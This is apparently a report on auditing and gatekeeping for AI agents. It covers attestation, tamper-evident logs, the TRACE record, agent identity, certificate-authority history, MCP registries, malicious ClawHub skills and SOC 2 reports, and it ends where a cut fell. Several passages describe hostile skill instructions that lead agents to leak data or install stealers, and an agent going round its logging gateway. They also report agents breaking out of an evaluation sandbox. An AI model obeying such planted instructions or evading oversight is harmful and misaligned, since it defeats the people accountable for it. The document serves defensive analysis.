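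Suppose the approved policy forbids the agent from changing bank details based on the contents of an invoice. If one of the vendor's engineers swaps in a looser policy, *H(D)* changes and the check fails. But if the approved policy itself allows the agent to change bank details this way, the check succeeds and the attacker still gets the money.

An auditor can compute the approved hash itself by building the program from its source code, or it can accept a hash from the vendor. If it accepts the vendor's hash, attestation shows only that the vendor runs the program it claims to run, not what that program does.

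Another limit is that the chip measures the program when it loads, so the measurement would not change if an attacker later exploited a bug in the running program. AgenTrust's gateway treats an attestation as fresh for 24 hours by default and obtains a new one whenever its policy reloads. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026) is a draft architecture for repeating attestation continuously, and its May version was still open to public comment.

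### A log with an outside witness

Attestation identifies the program, but an auditor also needs to know what the program did. An append-only log can record those actions. Its keeper can add entries but cannot change or remove any without detection. Such logs usually rely on a hash tree and an outside witness.

Suppose the invoice agent's log contains four records:

- A: read invoice 107
- B: found the matching purchase order
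- C: changed the supplier's bank account
- D: scheduled the payment

The logging software computes the hash of each record, which gives *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It then combines them in pairs:

- *p* = *H(a, b)*
- *q* = *H(c, d)*
- *r* = *H(p, q)*

The last value, *r*, is the root of the tree. The vendor sends it to the witness, an independent organisation that signs it, dates it and keeps a copy. If the vendor later deletes record C or changes the account number in it, the tree's root will no longer match the witness's copy.

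An auditor can also confirm that record C belongs to the log without seeing the other records. The vendor hands over C and the hashes *d* and *p*. The auditor computes *c* from C, then *q* from *c* and *d*, then *r* from *p* and *q*, and compares *r* with the witness's copy. Even for a log of about a million records, the vendor would have to supply only twenty hashes.

When the agent adds a fifth record, E, the new root is *H(r, e)*. The witness already has *r*, so it needs only *e*, not the invoices themselves, to confirm that the first four records are unchanged before it signs again. Web browsers rely on public logs of this type, in a system called Certificate Transparency, to expose website certificates that should not have been issued.

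The witness protects a record only after it receives a root that covers that record. If the vendor sends one root a day, it has up to a day to rewrite record C. The witness also cannot verify that a record is true.

Engineers have proposed several versions of this arrangement for agents through the IETF, which develops internet standards. In one draft, the company operating the agent issues the records and an independent "evidence custodian" holds the log. *The Agent Record* (August 2026) has witnesses countersign a separate log for each agent. *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) proposes a common format for an agent's messages, tool calls and reasoning traces. Anyone can submit a draft, and none of these is an adopted standard.

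### What a TRACE record contains

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) combines a hardware attestation with a record of an agent's policy and tool calls. Its backers introduced it at the Confidential Computing Summit in June 2026. On 25 August, the non-profit Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would take over governance of the specification. The technical work is hosted by the Coalition for Secure AI, which wrote the responsibility framework that assigns one accountable party to each component.

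Accounts of who wrote TRACE differ slightly. The Linux Foundation credits Microsoft, the chip makers AMD and Intel, the security company OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. The institute's announcement, TII (2026), describes Microsoft as a supporter rather than a founding collaborator. Poireault names OPAQUE as the developer and the other four as supporters. In all three accounts, OPAQUE contributed the specification.

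AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1*, the project's June release, includes a sample record for an agent that processes payments. The table lists its main parts.

| Part | Content of the sample | What an auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | An identifier for the payments agent | Which agent acted |
| Model | Provider, name, version and a hash of the weights | Whether the model has changed |
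| Runtime | Type of processor and its measurement | Which software ran in the trusted environment |
| Policy | Hash and version of the rules, and whether the software enforced them | Whether the approved rules applied |
| Data class | "Confidential" | How sensitive the data was |
| Tool transcript | A hash and a count of three calls | Whether a transcript that the operator supplies later is the original |
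| Build provenance | The system that built the software, and a hash | Where the software came from |
| Appraisal | A verifier's positive verdict | Who judged the evidence, and under which policy |
| Transparency | An address in a public registry | Where to find the log entry |

A signature covers the whole record, and TRACE takes most of its parts from existing standards.

The sample contains less about the agent's actions than readers might infer from the table. The June format gives only a hash of the tool transcript, so an auditor would need the transcript itself to learn which tools the agent called. By October, AgenTrust's gateway had added an entry for each call with the tool's name, the class of data and the decision to allow, block or redact it. For the forged invoice, those entries would show that the agent changed a supplier record and scheduled a payment, and that the policy allowed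 both. They would not include the account number, so the auditor would have to match them with the connector's records or the manufacturer's bank statement to find it.

The hash of the model's weights is also hard to obtain. The sample names Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose weights Anthropic does not release. A gateway on the harness vendor's server cannot measure weights on another company's machines, so this part of the record would depend on the model provider or its host.

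### What works today and what is planned

cMCP, an open-source gateway, is the main software that produces TRACE records. It handles calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools. The agent sends every tool call to the gateway, which runs in a trusted execution environment and checks the call against written rules. The gateway allows the call, blocks it or removes part of the data, and adds the decision to a log in which each entry depends on the previous one. At the end of a session, it signs a record with a key that never leaves the trusted environment. Operators can also configure it to produce a record for each call.

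Anyone can check a record with a free program, without contacting the company that issued it. The program checks the signature, the policy's hash and the consistency of the log. The relying party still has to know which policy hash it approved.

| Function | Status in the project's 2026 documents |
|---|---|
| Gateway with signed records | Available as a developer preview that may still change |
| Check of AMD and Intel attestations | Tested on genuine evidence from Microsoft's and Google's clouds |
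| Check of attestations from a separate security chip (TPM) | Available, but without the same test as of July |
| Attestation of Nvidia graphics processors | In the June specification, but only planned for the gateway |
| Entry of each record in a public log | In progress as of July |
| Attestation of the tool's own server | Planned |

The gateway also runs on an ordinary laptop in software mode. The resulting record has a valid signature but no hardware proof, so an auditor has to check which mode produced it. If enforcement is set to advisory mode, the gateway logs a forbidden call but lets it through, so a genuine record could show that the agent broke the rules and nothing stopped it.

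The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads of TRACE within ten weeks. Download counts include downloads by automated builds and by people only trying the software, so they do not show how many companies rely on it. The gateway's June release page, *cMCP*, listed OPAQUE's own attestation service as an option nobody had yet implemented.

For the invoice agent, the most important gap is at the connector. The gateway can show that it forwarded an order to pay €4,200, but what the connector did with the order will remain outside the attested boundary until the planned extension to tool servers exists.

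### Which agent acted, and for whom

A record of an action is of little use if nobody can tell who performed it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that society needs shared technical systems outside the agents, much as online shopping relies on secure web protocols. These systems would attribute actions to agents and people, shape how agents interact with one another, and detect and undo harm.

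For attribution, they propose three tools. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company accountable for it. Certification attaches checked claims about the agent's properties or behaviour. An agent identifier marks a particular running agent so others can look up this information. A supplier that received a strange message from the invoice agent could use the identifier to find out that the manufacturer is accountable for the agent and whether anyone had tested it.

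Common practice is far from this. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), written in March by a group within the foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, calls credential sharing the most pressing threat to agent security. Users give an agent their own passwords, keys or login sessions, and every log then attributes the agent's actions to the user. Members reported that private equity firms let agents open files and email as partners of the firm, and that insurers' agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. After a bad decision, an investigator cannot tell from the log whether the person or the agent made it. These are members' observations and the group gives no counts, but sharing credentials has this effect on logs however common it is.

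The Foundation recommends that each agent have its own identity, with a verifiable link to the person or organisation it acts for. The agent should receive delegated credentials, or tokens, that permit a specific task and expire within minutes. The group had seen a working system with tokens that lasted four months, long enough for a thief to use them many times.

A token for the invoice agent might permit one payment of up to €4,200 to one supplier within the next five minutes. If the agent uses a sub-agent to read a scanned invoice, it should pass on a narrower token that permits only reading that file. The sub-agent's permitted actions are then a subset of the agent's, which are a subset of those the manufacturer permits. A hostile instruction in the scan could mislead the sub-agent, but the sub-agent's token would not allow it to pay anyone.

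Short-lived tokens can also make an investigation harder, because the permission has disappeared by the time anyone looks. The Foundation therefore wants systems to log who issued each token, which agent received it, who originally authorised the task, what the token allowed and for how long, and whether the final system accepted it. The manufacturer could then trace a payment back through every delegation.

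Some questions about agent identity have no agreed answer. The Foundation does not know whether an agent should keep its identity after an update that makes it behave quite differently. If an agent serves a chat channel of twelve people with different permissions, current standards do not specify whose permissions apply. Agents from different companies also need a way to decide whose credentials to trust. The Foundation recommends a framework of trusted authorities and gives its own standard, OpenID Federation, as an example.

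An agent's identity also has to be tied to attestation of its software, because a token shows that the agent has permission to act but not that the software holding the token is what the manufacturer approved. Slides by pkhandavilli (2026) for the June summit listed attested agent identity among four gaps that nobody had closed. TRACE addresses this gap by putting the agent's identifier and the software's measurement in one signed record.

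The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative has three aims: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity (ANSI, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). NIST staff have since written about identity in *Back to the Future* (Fisher, August 2026) and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, October 2026).

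In October, NIST also published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with NSA and CISA. It contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and it may also apply to deployers. One practice is to secure the systems that monitor agents, and another is to collect and retain evidence. An auditor could cite the guidance when asking for protected logs, but it does not oblige a company to provide them.

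### What a valid record does not establish

A TRACE record of the payment on the forged invoice could pass every check. Mboizi (2026) explains in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* that such evidence does not prove that the model's decisions were correct, safe or lawful. But it does narrow the dispute, because the vendor could no longer say that a stricter policy had been in force. The manufacturer could argue instead about whether the policy was adequate.

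A record with a valid signature can also be incomplete. Khare, an engineer who built a logging tool for coding agents, observes that no such tool can record an event it never receives. A gateway receives only the calls that pass through it. If the invoice agent can also open the bank's website in a browser, it can make a payment that doesn't appear in the gateway's log, and every signature and hash will still be correct.

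This weakens one of OPAQUE's arguments for TRACE. The company cited the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Poireault, OPAQUE said that written policies and sandbox settings do not prove which controls stayed in force. That is true, and attested records could have supplied some of that proof. But an agent that escapes its restrictions may also bypass the gateway, which then cannot record its actions.

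To test whether a record is complete, an auditor needs a second source that the agent cannot avoid. The cloud provider could use its network rules to show that the agent could reach outside systems only through the gateway. The manufacturer could also compare the gateway's log with its bank statement. If the bank lists 412 payments and the log only 410, two payments bypassed the gateway.

Attestation also requires the auditor to trust new parties, starting with the chip maker. Siddique, who supports TRACE, cites TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated AMD and Intel systems. They used a device that cost less than $1,000 and sat between the processor and its memory. With such a key, an attacker can sign a false statement that a verifier will accept. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which most criminals lack but a cloud provider's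 staff may have. Customers therefore still rely on the cloud provider to guard its buildings and supervise its employees, although attestation was supposed to reduce that reliance.

The second is the verifier, which chooses the approved hashes and decides whether to accept a processor with a known flaw. A manufacturer that sees only a positive verdict depends on those choices as much as it would on an auditor's opinion.

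### When one company hosts, sells and sets the standard

OPAQUE contributed the TRACE specification and also sells a product that issues this type of evidence. Enterprise AI World's *OPAQUE Unveils OPAQUE 3.0 Delivering an Agent Governance Toolkit with Verifiable Identity* reports that the product gives auditors, regulators and customers a receipt they can check without trusting OPAQUE. The company will gain if buyers and regulators begin to ask for such receipts. Siddique, who led the development of cMCP, is OPAQUE's chief platform officer. The other backers also have a commercial interest in TRACE, since AMD and Intel sell the processors it relies on and Microsoft rents out cloud machines that contain them.

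These interests do not make the specification wrong. Few outsiders know enough about attestation hardware to write a workable standard, and the companies have published theirs for anyone to examine and use. Siddique argues that producing evidence should be free and open, while the authority that vouches for it at scale should be a commercial service. He compares this to website security, where anyone can create a key but browsers rely on certificate authorities. He acknowledges that a commercial authority could concentrate power again and that a format tends to drift toward the needs of its largest user.

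The Linux Foundation's governance limits any one company's control over the text of the standard, but it does not determine who runs the verifier, keeps the records or pays for verification. Suppose the cloud provider that hosts the invoice agent also sells the verification service. The provider then has a reason not to report a failed attestation, because its own hosting may be at fault. If the harness vendor pays for the verification, it can switch to a verifier with a more lenient approved list. In both cases the signatures would be genuine, and the manufacturer would have no simple way to notice the problem.

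An auditor can avoid part of this conflict by running the open-source verifier itself. It could agree the policy's hash with the manufacturer in advance, compute the software's hash from the source code and have an unrelated organisation witness the log. The IETF draft with an independent evidence custodian follows the same principle. All this costs money and requires skills a medium-sized manufacturer is unlikely to have, so many buyers will probably accept the verdict of whichever service their vendor chose.

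The chip maker issues the certificates behind every attestation and can revoke them, which an auditor cannot do. After an attack like TEE.fail, the chip maker has to decide whether to withdraw trust from processors that its own customers are still using.

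## Platform vendors as gatekeepers: web browsers and directories of agent tools

Browser makers have faced the same kind of decision as the chip maker. They choose which companies may vouch for websites, and withdrawing a company's approval can stop sites that did nothing wrong from working. Companies that run directories of agent tools now decide which tools an agent's owner can easily find and install. The web's system is older, and several of its approved companies have failed publicly, so it offers evidence about what a gatekeeper needs.

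### How browser makers, certificate authorities and auditors divide the work

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser must check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site presents a certificate, a signed file that links its domain name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the domain, for example by having them place a random code on the site. The browser accepts the certificate only if it traces back to an authority on the browser maker's approved list. Nearly every authority on that list can issue certificates for any domain, so one careless authority endangers websites that have never dealt with it.

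Certificate authorities and browser makers write their common rules in the CA/Browser Forum. Its Baseline Requirements, in force since 2012, specify how an authority must verify control of a domain and what a certificate may contain. They also require the authority to revoke a faulty certificate within 24 hours in serious cases, such as a stolen key, and within five days in most others. A new rule needs two-thirds of the votes cast by authorities and more than half of those cast by browser makers.

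Browser makers can also act without the Forum, because a certificate authority has almost nothing to sell if browsers reject its certificates. In 2019 the authorities voted down a proposal to limit certificates to 398 days. Apple then announced that its Safari browser would reject new certificates that lasted longer, and the limit soon applied across the industry.

Each authority must also pay an auditor to examine it every year against a recognised set of criteria. Browser makers require the audit report for approval but do not promise to follow its conclusion. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) states that an authority's value to users of the Chrome browser must exceed the risk of keeping it on the list.

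### DigiNotar and the case for a public log

In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's domains. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers had certified DigiNotar against a European standard. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated the break-in, found that a single login with a weak password could reach all the servers that issued certificates, and that the servers it examined had no antivirus software.

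DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but did not tell the public. In late August, a Gmail user in Iran asked on a Google forum about a warning in Chrome. The browser contained a list of the keys that Google's sites should use, so it had detected the false certificate. Fox-IT found that the false Google certificate had reached about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. The main browser makers removed DigiNotar within days of the forum post, and the company went bankrupt in September.

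Chrome's built-in list protected few sites besides Google's. Other companies had no practical way to learn that an unfamiliar authority had issued a certificate in their name. Google engineers therefore proposed Certificate Transparency, which records certificates in public append-only logs. An authority submits each certificate to several logs and receives a signed timestamp from each. Chrome has required these timestamps for all newly issued certificates since 2018.

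Anyone can search the logs. A bank can spot a certificate that it did not order, and researchers can look for certificates that break the Baseline Requirements. If researchers find some from a period for which an auditor reported no problems, they have reason to question the auditor too. In 2016 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, concluded that the Chinese certificate authority WoSign had backdated certificates to get around a ban on an outdated signature method. Mozilla stopped trusting new WoSign certificates and stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited WoSign.

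### Symantec and Entrust

In 2015, Google found through the logs that Symantec, a much larger authority, had issued a certificate for google.com without Google's knowledge. Symantec said its staff had been running tests, and it counted 23 such certificates. Google then found more in the logs, and Symantec raised its count to more than 2,600 certificates, which its yearly audits had not revealed.

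In January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, found further improper certificates in the logs. The investigation led to outside partners that Symantec had allowed to approve certificates. Google concluded that Symantec had supervised these partners poorly and that at least 30,000 certificates were in doubt, while Symantec maintained that only 127 were improper.

Symantec had issued around 30% of the web's valid certificates in 2015, so removing it immediately would have disrupted a large part of the web. Chrome rejected the older certificates from April 2018 and the rest from October, which gave websites over a year to replace them. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert. The browsers had excluded DigiNotar in days, so an authority's size affected how quickly they could act.

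Entrust lost its approval in 2024 without any known break-in. Google cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, seen in the incident reports that certificate authorities must publish. Entrust's chief executive, Todd Wilkinson, told customers that the events had "no security implications", as quoted in Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*. Both accounts can be true, because Google was judging whether Entrust would respond properly to a future failure.

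Chrome kept accepting Entrust certificates with a log timestamp of 11 November 2024 or earlier and rejected any with a later timestamp. Because the timestamp comes from the log's operator, Entrust could not have extended the deadline by backdating certificates. DigiCert, which stood to win Entrust's customers, lists similar cut-offs of 15 November for Apple and 30 November for Mozilla. Entrust sold its public certificate business the following year.

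### The official registry of MCP servers

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The invoice agent's accounting connector could be one. In September 2025, the project that maintains the protocol launched an official registry as a "primary source of truth" for public servers (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The registry's backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub.

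Each registry entry gives a server's name, where to download or reach it, and how to run it. The software itself is hosted elsewhere. Before publishing, a provider must prove that it controls a GitHub account or a web domain. The account or domain name then forms part of the server's name, so the owner of example.com publishes under "com.example".

This is almost the same check that a certificate authority makes, and it has the same limit. The manufacturer learns who published the connector, but a verified publisher can still offer one that copies invoices to a stranger. The check can also fail. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports a flaw in earlier versions of the registry that could let a publisher link its name to software it did not control.

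According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the registry leaves it to others to examine code, namely the package registries that host the software and the marketplaces that copy the registry's entries and may add their own checks. Tadas Antanavicius, one of the registry's maintainers, told Socket, a software security company, that the project would start this way and postpone code scanning and defences against hostile tool descriptions.

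Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that do not work, but they keep servers with security vulnerabilities. When they remove a server, they mark its entry as deleted and leave the description readable. Each marketplace decides whether to drop the server too. The maintainers expect marketplaces to fetch updates about once an hour, so even a marketplace that drops removed servers may keep offering a malicious one until its next update.

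Some marketplaces do more. Docker, which distributes packaged software, ties each MCP server it builds to an exact version of the source code and uses AI to review changes before an update. It also labels publishers by how much it trusts them. Reviewing each update could catch a tool that turns malicious later, as postmark-mcp did, if the reviewer recognises the harmful code.

### Directories run by model companies

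Large model companies also run directories of tools for their own products. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers offer outside tools through vetted directories but still let users and businesses add their own. Such a directory is therefore a recommendation unless the deployer's administrators block unlisted tools. A company can test an unlisted tool in a sandbox before giving it real data.

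The level of checking can depend on what the customer pays. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026), Anthropic opened a marketplace of Claude add-ons to companies on its Team plan in February 2026. In August it began to scan add-ons for malicious code, but only for customers on its Enterprise plan, which requires at least 20 seats. Other customers have to read the code themselves. If the manufacturer had ten Claude users, it would have to buy ten extra seats to get the scan.

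A vendor can also close its directory. Google Cloud previewed a registry that could list MCP servers and switch them on or off. Its *Cloud API Registry release notes* record that the company shut down these functions in July 2026, less than eight months after the preview began. A deployer that had used the registry to control its agents' tools would have needed another way to do so.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

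OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer, and ClawHub is its marketplace for "skills". A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for doing a task. The agent follows the instructions with its own permissions, so a skill can do harm without containing any conventional malware. For example, a skill for summarising spreadsheets could include an instruction to "validate" each file by uploading it to an attacker's server.

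Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub. At the start of February 2026, the security company Koi used an OpenClaw agent to help examine all 2,857 skills then on the site, and a researcher confirmed the findings. Koi (2026) classed 341 skills as malicious and attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The attackers disguised these skills as cryptocurrency trackers, video tools and similar products, and instructed users to install a "prerequisite" that stole passwords and other private data. Koi sells protection against such tools, but it published the names of all 341 skills, so others could check its work.

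ClawHub responded the same month by checking every skill with VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus programs. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub computes a hash of the skill and asks VirusTotal whether it already has an analysis. If not, ClawHub uploads the whole skill, and a language model examines what the instructions and code would do. ClawHub approves skills with a benign result, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans all active skills every day. OpenClaw warned at the time that the scan was "not a silver bullet".

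Researchers continued to find malicious skills. *MalSkills* (2026), published in March, describes a detector that flagged 620 skills across seven marketplaces. Two reviewers confirmed 400 of them as malicious. Of these, 262 were previously undisclosed and were on three marketplaces, including ClawHub, that already had, or claimed to have, security checks. In June, *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reported 101 suspect skills on ClawHub, of which reviewers confirmed 48.

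| Count published | Source | ClawHub skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early February 2026 | Koi | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| 16 February 2026 | Koi | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |
| June 2026 | *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 30,228 | 48 | 0.2% |
| 1 June 2026 | OpenClaw | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |

The share of known malicious skills fell sharply, and the new scanning and removals probably contributed. But the sources used different methods, and their counts exclude any malicious skills those methods missed.

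### How long removal took

Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, looked for malicious skills that remained available between February and May 2026 and described five. Two installed password stealers using the same basic method as ClawHavoc, and ClawHub's automated audit had passed one of the two. Another security company had publicly disclosed a third skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May, at least six weeks later. ClawHub deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Palo Alto Networks now sells Koi's product, so it also gains from concern about skills.

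One of the five shows why a scan before publication is not enough. The skill offered financial advice, fetching its list of products from the publisher's server each time and directing users to links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time without changing the skill's files, so even a daily scan of those files would not detect the change.

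ClawHub acted faster in a case of impersonation. In June, Manifold Security disclosed 23 skills whose names falsely suggested that they came from OpenClaw or ClawHub, a practice known as scope squatting (Underhill, 2026, *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*). ClawHub tightened its naming rules the same day and removed all 23 skills within two days, according to a machine-written news brief, DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*. The faster response may be partly because a false name is easier to prove than a harmful purpose.

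Attackers can also wait until a skill has many users before adding malicious code. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that the security company Zenity Labs found attackers copying existing skills and later adding code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, though that figure does not show how many people were using a skill when attackers added the code.

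### What the scanners detect

In June ClawHub added SkillSpector, a scanner from NVIDIA that looks for risks specific to agents, such as hidden instructions. An AI agent from OpenAI then read the results from SkillSpector, VirusTotal and ClawHub's own rules, along with the publisher's history, and labelled each skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

OpenClaw published the results for 67,453 skills and reported that the scanners "barely overlap". It measured overlap by dividing the number of skills that both scanners flagged by the number that at least one of them flagged. For VirusTotal and SkillSpector, the calculation is:

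3,286 / (5,225 + 32,856 − 3,286) = 0.094

This figure overstates the disagreement, because SkillSpector flagged almost half of all skills and VirusTotal flagged fewer than 8%. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did, the overlap could not have exceeded 0.16. SkillSpector actually flagged 63% of the skills that VirusTotal flagged, compared with 49% of skills in general, so the two agree only slightly more often than they would by chance.

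Of the 206 skills whose final verdict was malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. The agent that gave the final verdicts had seen VirusTotal's results, so the verdicts are not an independent measure of VirusTotal's accuracy, though VirusTotal may still be better than SkillSpector at finding malicious skills.

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports the best independent test, which ran six detectors on collections of malicious and benign skills. The best detector in use at a marketplace, made by Cisco, missed 4.9% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8% of the benign ones. A detector that no marketplace had adopted missed 7.0% of the malicious skills but wrongly flagged only 6.3% of the benign ones.

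When few skills are malicious, a false positive rate of 17.8% means that most flagged skills are harmless. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills and 100 are malicious. The Cisco detector would catch about 95 of these but also flag about 1,760 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about one flagged skill in twenty would be malicious. If the marketplace blocked every flagged skill, it would lose nearly a fifth of its catalogue, and if it only showed warnings, users would learn to ignore them.

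Results also depended on the language model inside the detector. A scanner that ClawHub also uses, from the Chinese company Tencent, scored 0.16 with one model and 0.79 with another on a set of skills from real marketplaces. Missed attacks and false alarms both lower the score, and 1 is perfect. A marketplace that changes the model behind its scanner should therefore test the scanner again. Yang and colleagues did not test the agent that gives ClawHub's final verdict, and that agent may correct some of these errors.

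Determined testers can still get past security scanners. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company AIR got a harmless test skill past the Cisco and NVIDIA scanners and, by its own account, into 26,000 agents.

ClawHub now gives every skill a public audit page with a status, a risk level and an explanation of each finding. The page combines ClawHub's own analysis with results from SkillSpector and Tencent's scanner. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* says that the main question is whether a skill's name, description and requested permissions match its contents, and that a pass is no guarantee. As of November 2026, two other large skill directories, skills.rest and SkillsMP (which indexes over four million skill files), ran no scanner.

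### What browsers have that agent platforms lack

| | Web browsers | Official MCP registry | ClawHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main property checked | The applicant controls the domain | The publisher controls the account or domain | The skill does what it claims and is not malicious |
| Public record | Certificates in logs run by several organisations | Current and deleted entries, kept by the registry | Versions and audit results, kept by ClawHub |
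| Effect of exclusion | Browsers reject the authority's new certificates | The entry says "deleted", and marketplaces decide what to do | Users can no longer download the skill from ClawHub |

ClawHub tries to check a property that is much harder to define. When a suspicious certificate appears, the domain's owner can usually say whether they ordered it, but there is no equivalent person to ask about a skill. Yang and colleagues reviewed 157 skills from real marketplaces that earlier researchers had labelled malicious and confirmed only 95 as malicious. The others were harmless, merely risky or too unclear to judge. Experts who disagree about such cases will also disagree about whether a scanner, or an auditor who checked the scanner, made a mistake.

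ClawHub publishes enough for outsiders to examine some of its decisions. Yang and colleagues rebuilt its rule-based scanner from public code and ran it on six skills for which ClawHub had published reports. Their results matched ClawHub's for all six. They could not do this for the marketplace skills.sh, because its three scanners run only as remote services.

However, ClawHub keeps its own record. If it changed a published verdict after an attack, a customer without an earlier copy might be unable to prove the change. An outside log of each skill's hash and verdict would solve this problem and show whether ClawHub had scanned the same version that a user installed. The MCP registry could do the same for its entries. Such a log would not show whether a skill was safe, but it would let outsiders compare a platform's past verdicts with what they later learned. ClawHub has considered a step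 in this direction. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), the paper on its published scan results, lists signing approved skills as "proposed".

Exclusion is also a weaker sanction for a tool's publisher than for a certificate authority. A certificate authority needs the approval of a few browser makers, and losing it can end the business. ClawHub can hide a skill or ban an account, as OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* explains, but an attacker can open another account or publish elsewhere. Exclusion matters more to a legitimate company that wants customers to find its connector. Removing a malicious skill also does little for people who have already installed it, unless their agent's software checks for removals.

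### Gatekeepers with something to sell

Browser makers have conflicts of interest too. Google runs its own certificate authority, so Chrome's decision to stop trusting new Entrust certificates affected a competitor. But Entrust's incident reports were public, Google published its reasons, and Apple and Mozilla also stopped trusting new Entrust certificates. An outsider could therefore judge whether the decision was reasonable without relying on Google.

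A tool provider may have less protection. Suppose the harness vendor in the invoice example runs a directory and also sells its own accounting connector. It rejects a rival's connector for being able to read too many records, although its own connector can read just as many. If the vendor does not publish its criteria and results, the rival cannot show that the vendor applied the criteria unequally. The manufacturer would see only one approved connector and might assume that the rejected one was dangerous. None of the removals described above looks like an attempt to exclude a competitor, but the conditions for such an attempt exist. GitHub, for example, lists its own MCP server in its registry beside those of other companies.

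Income from listings creates the opposite incentive. A platform that takes a share of each sale, or attracts customers with a large catalogue, loses money when it rejects a popular tool. It may therefore issue a warning instead of blocking the tool, or take longer to investigate. A platform can also charge for the check itself, as Anthropic in effect does if Novaknown is right. Customers with the smallest security budgets then receive the least protection.

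Appeals do not remove these conflicts, because the MCP registry and ClawHub each handle appeals against their own decisions. A rejected provider would have a better chance if the platform published its criteria and findings and applied the same tests to its own tools. The manufacturer could ask for this before choosing a harness, while it can still choose another vendor.

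## SOC 2 reports and the Delve affair

Before choosing a harness, the manufacturer will probably ask each vendor for a SOC 2 report. The report is useful only if an independent accountant has examined the vendor. In March 2026, former customers of Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain these reports, alleged that Delve had been writing the accountants' conclusions itself.

### What the accountant examines

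SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, where "controls" are the measures a company takes to keep its systems secure and reliable. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for certified public accountants in the United States, established SOC examinations in 2011 for companies that handle other companies' data. In *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, a podcast from the AICPA's magazine Journal of Accountancy, the institute's vice president Amy Pawlicki says that SOC 2 gives the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. She stresses that it is not a certification, because each examination covers different things.

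The accountant tests the company's controls against the AICPA's trust services criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The company decides which categories to include. Security is the usual minimum, and every additional category requires its own controls and tests. The criteria are general, so the company also chooses its controls. For example, the criteria require a company to restrict access to its systems, but it can do so with passwords, hardware keys or something else.

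A report has up to five sections, and different parties write them.

| Section | Content | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's report | The scope of the work and the opinion | Accountant |
| Management's assertion | A signed statement that the description is accurate and the controls meet the criteria | Company |
| System description | The service, its suppliers and its security measures | Company |
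| Controls and tests | Each control, how the accountant tested it and the result | Company lists the controls, accountant writes the tests and results |
| Other information | Anything the company wants to add, such as why a control failed | Company |

In a Type I examination, the accountant judges whether the description is fair and the controls are suitably designed as of a single date. In a Type II examination, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often three to twelve months. Suppose the harness vendor states that a second engineer approves every change to the agent's software. For a Type I report, the accountant could read the procedure and look at one example. For a Type II report, the accountant would select a sample of changes from the whole period and check that a second engineer approved each one.

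Sampling can miss problems. If 5% of changes went through without approval, a random sample of 25 would contain none of them about 28% of the time (0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28). This is one reason accountants speak of reasonable assurance rather than certainty.

The accountant's opinion can be unqualified, often called "clean", or qualified, which means the controls fell short in some respect. An adverse opinion means the failures are serious and widespread. An accountant who cannot obtain enough evidence may decline to give an opinion. Even a clean report can list individual tests that failed, so a buyer has to read the test results as well as the opinion.

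### Suppliers and customers in the report

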